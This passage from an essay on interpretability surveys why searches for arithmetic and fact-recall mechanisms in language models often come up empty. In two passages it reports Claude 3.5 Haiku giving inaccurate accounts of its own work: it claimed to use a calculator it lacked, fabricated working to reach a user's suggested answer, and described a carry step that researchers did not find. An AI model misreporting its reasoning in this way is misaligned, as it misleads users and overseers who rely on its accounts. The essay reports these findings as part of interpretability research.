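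A fairer control would be a model of the same size with a known procedure built in, for instance by training it until carry swaps give the predicted answers. Even then, a mechanism that researchers build in may be neater than one that develops in ordinary training.

### Circuit tracing on a known mechanism

The AI company Goodfire ran a test of this kind in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. When GPT-2 Small completes the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it gives higher probability to years after 1711. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already traced part of this behaviour to MLP neurons that together raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire applied circuit tracing, the method Anthropic used on 36 + 59, and replaced the neurons with about 590,000 artificial features.

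The features only partly matched the known neurons. Several of the most influential features promote later years, but one of them promotes high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it can promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another has an effect only for starting years from 06 to 14, and another only for 11. A feature that ranked 14th out of 137 wrongly promotes low numbers. Others promote even numbers or multiples of 5. Goodfire notes that some of the features look more like lookups of special cases than the original neurons do, and that they resemble the heuristics in Claude's addition.

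Someone who did not know about the neurons could easily mistake these features for a bag of heuristics. Circuit tracing may therefore find a general mechanism but make it look like a set of narrow rules. We cannot tell from one task how often this happens. Goodfire studied the features only at the final token and chose them with a single prompt about 1711, which favours features that respond to 11. The original account of the neurons was also incomplete, so some of the unexpected features may reflect real parts of the computation.

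Feature splitting is another reason to expect this kind of error. It occurs when features are more specific than the concept a researcher wants to study. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the problem in *Circuit Tracing*. They wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features seemed to become narrower as the replacement model grew. In arithmetic, splitting could turn one general rule for adding last digits into dozens of separate features.

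### An empty search for cos(23423)

Anthropic's researchers also failed to find a mechanism when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required cos(23423). The model had no calculator, but it wrote in its working that it had used one. The researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt affect one another and the output. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, which suggested that the model was guessing. But the researchers said they could not rule out a calculation that their method does not show. For example, the model might be more likely to output certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

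Their conclusion is plausible, but mainly because such a calculation was unlikely from the start. In radians, the model would have to remove 3,727 full turns from 23,423, leaving about 5.57, and then find its cosine, about 0.755. Suppose that, before seeing the graph, we put the chance that the model does this at 5 per cent. If the graph would reveal such a calculation 30 per cent of the time, the null result lowers that chance only to 3.6 per cent.

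The researchers also studied two related problems. One required the square root of 0.64, and its graph did show the model using the square root of 64. The method can therefore find a calculation in this setting, though this calculation was much easier.

In the other case, a user asked for the same cosine but said they had worked out the final answer by hand as 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from 4. Its next step would be to multiply by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the model changed its working to reach them, whereas on the square-root problem it kept reaching the correct answer. This is positive evidence for a rival explanation, and much stronger than the absence of a calculation in the first graph.

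### What an attribution graph leaves out

The features in a replacement model do not reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers exactly. An attribution graph represents the difference with error nodes, which affect later features but have no inputs, so researchers cannot trace where their information comes from. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt was a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. If an error node contained the carry in an addition problem, the carry would be just as hard to trace.

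The graphs also don't show why each position attends to the others as strongly as it does. The method holds those strengths fixed and follows only the information that moves between positions. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer to a feature on the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The graphs could miss a Clock for the same reason, because its multiplication can take place in attention, and with attention held fixed, one factor would look like a constant.

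The graphs also omit inactive features. If a model represents "no carry" by keeping a carry feature inactive, the graph for 42 + 35 will not include that feature. Researchers also prune the graphs to make them readable. The default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Pruning is probably more likely to remove a mechanism made up of many small contributions than one made up of a few large ones.

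Even a complete graph could be wrong about the original model, because the replacement model might reach the same output in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by changing features and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later.

### How other methods miss a mechanism

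Patching and ablation usually test one component at a time, so they may find no large effect anywhere if a computation is spread over hundreds of neurons. High faithfulness limits this problem because it means that little of the behaviour depends on components outside the circuit. But a carry could still be spread thinly across the neurons inside the circuit.

Linear probes and swaps can miss a value that the model stores non-linearly. Suppose two neurons have activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when there is a carry, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when there is not. If the patterns are equally common, each neuron averages zero in both cases, so comparing averages gives no direction in which to push the activations. A linear probe also fails, because no straight line separates the carry points from the others. A later MLP layer could still read the carry. More flexible maps do not solve the problem,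 because Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can make any algorithm appear to fit.

The researchers may also look for the wrong values. One way to solve 226 − 68 is to add 32 to 68 to round it up to 100. Subtracting 100 from 226 gives 126, and adding the 32 back gives 158. This procedure works for every problem and has identifiable intermediate values, but researchers looking for the two borrows of the school method would miss those values. Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. Even for XOR, they counted 56 formulas within their depth limit.

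Studies that examine only the final token miss anything the model computes at earlier tokens. In the multiplication network of Satariyan and colleagues, for example, the carry was located at the spaces between digits. This matters less for problems like "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B, where the model seems to combine the two numbers only at the final position.

Studying only the problems a model answers correctly makes a mechanism harder to recognise, because a sound procedure and the heuristics then lead to the same answer. Some of the best evidence that Llama-3.1-8B adds first and then converts the sum into a month came from questions it got wrong. This selection matters most in weak models, which may solve only the problems that simple rules can handle.

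Averaging over many problems can also combine a mechanism with something else in one circuit. Rai and colleagues, for example, got a single circuit for both addition and questions about boxes. A circuit for subtraction could likewise combine a borrow procedure that handles some problems with heuristics that handle the rest.

Even when a description fits a network perfectly, others may fit equally well, as in the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues. When they enlarged both hidden layers of similar networks from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number, so language models, which learn many tasks, may also have fewer interpretations. But a heuristic description that fits a model well does not rule out an algorithmic one that fits equally well.

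A null result from one set of analysis choices may also not hold under another reasonable set. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, unlike those that Makou and colleagues extracted from the Pythia models.

### Heuristics alongside an algorithm

A model can contain both heuristics and something more reliable. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven language models add the right number of closing parentheses, from one to four, to a line of code. All seven were always correct when the line needed one or two, but GPT-2 XL failed every time it needed three or four.

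The researchers scored each attention head and neuron by which answer its own output would favour. In CodeLlama-7b, one head was right almost 100 per cent of the time on all four versions of the task, while the full model averaged 96 per cent. Most of the accurate components worked on only one version and added noise on the others. When the researchers amplified the outputs of GPT-2 XL's ten most reliable heads, by at most a factor of two, the model's accuracy rose from 0 to about 100 per cent. GPT-2 XL already had heads that favoured the right answer, but less reliable components had outweighed them.

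The same could happen with 226 − 68. Suppose a model's heuristics favour 168 over 158 by 2 logits, while a borrow procedure favours 158 by 1.5. The model would answer 168, and a researcher who looks for the largest contributions would find the heuristics. Doubling the procedure's output would put 158 ahead by 1 logit.

Rai and colleagues also tried their method on arithmetic, but the results are weak evidence for a hidden algorithm. Amplifying 30 heads raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on multiplication from 14.4 to 34.7 per cent. In Llama3-8B, which is much better at arithmetic, the gains ranged from 0.1 percentage points for subtraction to 6 for multiplication. They use "sound mechanism" to mean a component that is accurate on more than one version of a task, not a procedure with intermediate values. For arithmetic, they ranked heads only by how reliably each one promotes the right answer,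 so a head that passes on the output of heuristics could also rank highly.

Their study also suggests why removing a component may have little effect. In Pythia-6.9B, amplifying either of two separate sets of four heads raised accuracy on parentheses to nearly 100 per cent. If each set can also do the task without amplification, removing one would change little.

Evidence that heuristics produce most of a model's answers is therefore evidence about what currently determines its behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that the model contains no algorithm, because a model can contain an algorithm that doesn't control its answers, as the Clock's network did for part of its training.

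### What a strong null report should state

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes recent calls for interpretability researchers to make claims that others can falsify and reproduce. For a claim that a mechanism is absent, a report would need to include:

- the procedure and intermediate values that the researchers looked for, and the result that would have counted as finding them, both fixed before the search;
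- the model, number range, prompt format, layers and token positions, and whether the problems included ones that the model gets wrong;
- the detection rate on positive controls, how many controls there were, and how they differ from the model under study;
- the smallest contribution to the answer that the search could have detected;
- how much of the behaviour remains unexplained, including error nodes and neurons without a label;
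- whether the result holds when researchers remove components in groups or make other reasonable choices in the analysis;
- how well any rival explanation predicts the model's behaviour on problems that the researchers did not use to develop it.

In an invented example, researchers might report that linear swaps at every layer of Llama3-8B found no borrow in 1,000 subtraction problems. They could add that the same swaps found the borrow in 16 of 20 control models of similar size that had one built in, but would miss a borrow that changes the answer's logit by less than 0.5. This claim is narrower than "the model has no algorithm for subtraction", but it lets readers estimate how likely a borrow is. If the controls are representative, a reader who started with even odds would now put the chance that the model uses a borrow of the kind tested at 17 per cent.

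## What can be learned from finding no dedicated mechanism?

If a careful search makes it unlikely that a model has a dedicated mechanism for subtraction, people who rely on the model might use that finding to predict its mistakes, choose how to correct them, or decide how far to trust it on untested problems. Researchers might use it to judge how long an explanation of the model has to be. The finding helps least with predicting mistakes.

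### Predicting mistakes

A model without a general procedure may fail on new problems, but knowing that it lacks one isn't enough to predict which problems it will get wrong. The best predictions have come from claims about what a model does compute. Quirke and Barez knew how many columns their network's attention heads could cover, so they could predict that it would fail on sums like 445 + 555. If Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B look one column ahead, as has been proposed, they should make errors when the next column sums to 9, and both models did worse on those problems.

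The bag of heuristics has a weaker record of predicting errors. Nikankin and colleagues tested the prediction that Llama3-8B fails on problems that match fewer heuristic neurons, and it was wrong. The neurons did give slightly less support to the correct answer on failed problems, but measuring that support requires running the model and already knowing the answer, so it may help explain a failure afterwards but doesn't predict one. Dalton's test with distractors, sums that only look as if they contain a long chain of carries, supported heuristics more clearly. Olmo-3 did worst on these sums, and predicting that required no knowledge of individual neurons.

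Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that correct predictions about unseen data are the main way to judge a theory, and that AI researchers rarely make them. One of their examples is Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a proboscis long enough to reach the nectar, and the moth was found more than four decades later. An equivalent for arithmetic would be to list, before running a model, the subtraction problems it will get wrong and the wrong answers it will give. The list would also have to predict errors more accurately than a simple rule such as "problems with two borrows fail most often".

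### Repairing wrong answers

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that improving arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, rather than adjustments after training such as steering a model's activations. This is a natural inference if each answer depends on many separate rules, because then there is no single faulty step to correct.

Naganna and colleagues and Du and colleagues later repaired answers by changing neurons, but both methods need to be given the right answer, either by a run that has already produced it or by a person who knows the digit. These repairs show that a model's late neurons can output the right answer, but they don't show that the model has become better at finding it. Amplifying reliable attention heads doesn't require the answer to each new problem, but in Llama3-8B it raised accuracy by at most 6 percentage points.

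These results therefore don't rule out the suggestion that different training would help, but the evidence for it comes mostly from small networks. In one such study, a network learned multiplication when the digits were separated by spaces, and weight decay led another network to switch from memorised answers to the Clock. Nikankin and colleagues say it is unclear whether regularisation, of which weight decay is one form, would help language models. They suspect that models may keep using simple strategies learned early in training. Users may find it easier to have the model write out its steps or call a calculator.

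A repair applied to every problem can also spoil correct answers. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that operates websites and sometimes tries to use buttons or search boxes that aren't on the page. It invented 32.6 per cent of its 2,071 actions in this way. Steering the activations corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions but broke 7 per cent of the valid ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, errors would fall from 675 to about 200.

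At the same rates, the repair would make a model that is already good at arithmetic less accurate. Llama3-8B gets 97 per cent of additions right, so in 1,000 sums the repair would correct about 25 of the 30 wrong answers but spoil 68 of the 970 right ones.

### Trusting a model on untested problems

High accuracy on a test can hide a systematic failure if the test rarely includes the problems that cause it. For example, a model might add five-digit numbers correctly unless a carry starts in the units and passes through all four other columns, as in 44,445 + 55,555 = 100,000. About one random problem in 22,000 is of this kind. A test of 1,000 random problems has about a 4 per cent chance of including one, so the model would probably get a perfect score.

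Researchers who know a model's carry procedure and how many columns it covers can immediately write down a problem the model will fail. If they have found only heuristics, they have to look for failures by testing unusual problems. A null result is useful as a reason not to assume that success on three-digit numbers will carry over to longer ones. The same caution applies to a real procedure, which may also have limits, but it is more pressing when a search finds heuristics.

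Asking the model how it works cannot replace these tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1, although researchers had found no such step in the features they traced.

### Local rules in OthelloGPT

Subtraction has a very short exact description, so researchers could reasonably hope to find a short procedure in a model that subtracts well. If the model has no such procedure, an accurate explanation of it has to be longer, and for Llama3-8B it might have to list thousands of neurons and their rules. For other tasks, a short procedure may not fit inside the network, or may not exist.

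In the board game Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of one or more of the opponent's pieces, which then change sides. Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, to predict legal next moves from sequences of random legal moves. The model never receives a picture of the board, but linear probes can read the state of every square from its activations. When researchers edit the activations to change the probes' readings, the model predicts moves that are legal on the board that matches the new readings.

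Researchers first trained linear probes to tell whether each piece was black or white, and the probes did poorly. Other researchers then trained linear probes to tell whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, and these were almost perfectly accurate. The earlier null result came from choosing the wrong variable.

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Karvonen, Rager and two co-authors studied how the model works out the board from the moves, and the legal moves from the board. They found that when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the model's estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the opponent". The rule also applies when B4 or C4 belongs to the player, where it is wrong. In those cases, the model settles on the right state only in later layers. Its estimates for many squares rise and fall from layer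 to layer, as they would expect if it were adding up many unreliable rules.

For the legal moves, the researchers looked for neurons that detect lines of pieces. Othello has 1,036 patterns that each make a move to a particular square legal. They found 610 neurons that were active almost exactly when the board contained one of a small group of these patterns. By this strict standard, neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 per cent of all the patterns. Ablating such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5 per cent and barely changed the probability of other moves. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability of the matching move by an average of 15 per cent, so the neurons there suppress moves.

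Their best guess was that OthelloGPT uses only a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also uses a short algorithm. They also suggested that heuristics might explain why the model's top prediction is an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time. They left checking whether those errors fall on rare positions for later work.

The neurons for legal moves are weaker evidence for heuristics than they seem. Together, the 1,036 patterns are the exact rule for legal moves, written out square by square, so a network that detected all of them would apply that rule to every board. A reply to the post argues similarly that a textbook addition circuit inside a neural network would consist of simple Boolean operations and could look like a mass of unrelated checks. It proposes calling the checks an algorithm if a short description can generate the full list. By that standard,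 the unreliable rules for tracking the board are better evidence of heuristics than the pattern neurons.

Another reply is that a transformer with OthelloGPT's architecture probably could not do much better. To work out which pieces a move flips, the model needs to know the board before that move. The obvious procedure therefore takes up to 60 sequential steps, but OthelloGPT has only eight layers. By contrast, networks with one to three layers have learned exact procedures for addition. Failing to find a procedure in OthelloGPT is therefore less surprising than failing to find one for addition in a 32-layer language model.

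*How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) later applied sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a larger set of features, to the same kind of model. Early layers detected board patterns, and deeper layers tracked how the board changed with each move. These findings clarify what the model represents at each depth, but do not settle whether a short rule generates its updates to the board.

### A search for how a model recalls facts

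Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind had less success in *Fact Finding*. They tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B completes sentences such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", using facts about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, which still produced the right sport 86 per cent of the time. They then tried to work out how those layers do it.

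Perhaps single neurons recognise whole names. One neuron might respond only to "Michael" followed by "Jordan" and write everything the model knows about him into the residual stream. Google DeepMind's researchers derived several predictions from this idea, and they failed:

- The five layers should work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them damaged performance.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Jordan, the neurons' effects were almost unrelated, except for two that were both years.
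- The neurons that feed the answer should combine the two names themselves. In the median case, only about 23 per cent of the combining happened in the neuron, and earlier layers had done the rest.

The team also considered whether the early layers scramble each name into a unique code, which later layers look up. If so, probes should fail to read the sport in the early layers and then suddenly succeed. Instead, the probes improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The evidence did fit a weaker version, in which the early layers do some scrambling and also store some information about the sport, but the team found that version extremely hard to falsify.

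The team found some meaningful neurons. The most notable one was more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External links". The team thought they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup.

Google DeepMind's researchers also argued that such a failure should be expected in a task of pure memorisation, because the examples share no features that help with new ones. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not help to work out Donovan Mitchell's team, so the network's intermediate steps have nothing general to represent. They point out that any neuron can still be described by listing its activation for each athlete, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. But that list is a lookup table,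 and a sum of such tables is no shorter than the original list of facts.

They place tasks that they call "memorisation with rules of thumb" between memorisation and a general procedure. For example, adding "s" gives the plural of most English nouns, but a speaker has to memorise "children". An explanation of a model that forms plurals could include the rule but would also need a list of exceptions. Arithmetic in a language model may be similar if the model's heuristics cover most problems and it memorises answers to some of the rest.

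The argument is convincing for pure memorisation, but recalling athletes' sports is only close to that. A surname alone allows better-than-chance guesses about an athlete's sport, and names may also indicate where someone comes from. The argument also covers only how a model looks up a fact. The team recommended treating the early layers as a black box and studying how later layers use the facts they supply.

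The shortest description of the athletes is roughly a list of 1,500 names and sports, so a researcher should expect to find no short procedure for them. In contrast, one line describes all 45,451 subtraction problems that Nikankin and colleagues used, and small networks can learn a short procedure for subtraction. The absence of such a procedure from a language model would therefore be evidence about how the model learned.

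Later work added to the account of factual recall without finding the missing procedure. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that several independent mechanisms help a model recall a fact, such as which country the Colosseum is in. The mechanisms differ in kind, but their contributions add up to favor the correct answer, much like those of the heuristics in arithmetic.

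Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* uses another method, which doesn't require explaining each fact. Weights probably store memorised content if a small change to them affects the loss on very few examples, and probably serve a shared computation if it affects the loss on many. Goodfire uses this difference to suppress memorised content. Researchers may therefore be able to separate memorisation from general computation even when they can't describe how the memorisation works.

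### Are heuristics all there is?

A forum essay from 2024, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, cites OthelloGPT to support the much broader claim that bags of heuristics are a useful model of everything neural networks compute, and that networks generalise by combining learned heuristics in new ways. The author adds, with less confidence, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them could be enough to reach artificial general intelligence and beyond.

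The essay grades what researchers would gain from understanding heuristics:

| Grade | What researchers would have |
|---|---|
| Weak victory | A list of heuristics, perhaps 1,000 to 1,000,000, that reproduces the model's output on one input |
| Medium victory | All the heuristics that a model uses for one task |
| Strong victory | Every heuristic in the model and how they combine |

Even a weak victory could help people audit a model, for instance by revealing that the model reached an ordinary answer in an unusual way. But a weak victory need not predict what the model does on other inputs. Nikankin and colleagues aim at a medium victory in their arithmetic work, with 3,200 neurons for each operator. They kept the neurons' real activations and did not rebuild the answers from the rules alone, so their explanation is incomplete by the essay's standard.

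The essay defines a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data. This definition covers much more than partial rules that respond to surface patterns. Checking whether a column needs a borrow would qualify, as would every other step of the school method for subtraction. By this definition, a dedicated mechanism is also a bag of heuristics, so finding one would not refute the essay.

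*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* acknowledges that an unlimited bag of heuristics can describe any network, and that simple rules are easier to find than complex structures, which biases the evidence. In the replies, one reader calls the theory unfalsifiable and asks why this isn't fatal. The author answers that people should be able to understand a network once researchers have split it into heuristics, a claim that could turn out to be false. The reader objects that each logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, but billions of them together are not. The author expects that AI tools would help and that researchers would not have to understand so many heuristics at once.

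Another suggestion in the replies was to limit what counts, for example by requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others in the layers below, or to pass on no more than 30 bits of information. The author preferred to collect more evidence before adding limits.

A more concrete dispute in the replies concerns shift ciphers, which replace each letter with one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "stay" becomes "tubz". GPT-4 was unusually good at decoding a shift of 13, which heuristics or memorised examples would explain, because that shift is by far the most common in online text. It also did better when the shift was small, even though small shifts are not the most common. One commenter took this as evidence of a noisy algorithm that moves through the alphabet one letter at a time. If each step had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the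 model would decode a letter correctly 95 per cent of the time with a shift of 1, but only about 60 per cent of the time with a shift of 10.

The essay's author replied that heuristics for moving from one letter to the next, which the model can chain only a limited number of times, would give the same result. By the end, the two largely agreed about what the model might be doing but differed over what to call it. The test also let the model write intermediate steps, so it doesn't show what happens in a single pass.

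Language models probably use more than heuristics in the narrower sense used for arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B can add 6 and 8 and pass the sum to later layers, which convert it into February. Heuristics that each separately add support for an answer would not explain this. Finding only heuristics in a model also wouldn't show that its abilities are severely limited. The essay points out that enough heuristics can approximate any function, and that search and planning could themselves be made of heuristics. Failing to find a neat planning procedure in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot plan.

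### Null results that go unreported

Failed searches for a mechanism are hard to count because unpublished failures leave little trace. In the *Fact Finding* project, for example, researchers also trained small networks to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of whole numbers, and found them no easier to interpret. A reader who corresponded with them reported that they had left these experiments out because the results were uniformly negative. They did so even though the project's main results were already negative and they described the project unusually openly.

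Part of the reason is probably that null results are harder to defend. Finding a circuit in one model counts as a discovery even if nobody knows whether other models have it, but when a search in one model fails, critics can reply that the researchers used the wrong method, looked in the wrong layer or chose an unusual model. Biderman and colleagues note that most circuit studies cover a single model and often a single checkpoint, so researchers seldom have the evidence to answer these objections.

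They also say that the needs of companies and worries about advanced AI push the field towards explaining why a finished model gave a certain output. A null result doesn't explain that. Judging research by its practical use could make null results harder or easier to publish. Aghzal and colleagues cite an argument that interpretability lacks standards based on usefulness and that few of its findings have led to concrete improvements. Under such a standard, a null result that stopped others from trying a repair that doesn't work would be worth publishing, but only if reviewers counted that as a use.

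Leaving out null results distorts the record even if every published experiment is honest. Suppose researchers search for a short mechanism in 100 tasks, and only 20 have one. Their method finds 16 of those 20 and wrongly reports a mechanism in 4 of the other 80. If they publish only the positive results, readers see 20 successes and no failures, so they overestimate how often models have short mechanisms and can't tell that a fifth of the published ones are wrong. Other teams may also repeat the 80 failed searches. The Google DeepMind team spent the equivalent of six or seven months of one person's full-time work before giving up on its lookup.

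Aghzal and colleagues show what a useful report of a partial failure can contain. They report that changing attention heads and MLP layers corrected at most 8.9 per cent of the invented actions. They also explain why standard patching was difficult. It needs pairs of similar inputs, only one of which leads to an invented action, but removing the valid action the model had chosen made it invent one in just 38 per cent of cases. If they had published only the 85 per cent success rate for steering, readers would not have learned that much of the effect disappears after a small change in how the prompt lists the actions.
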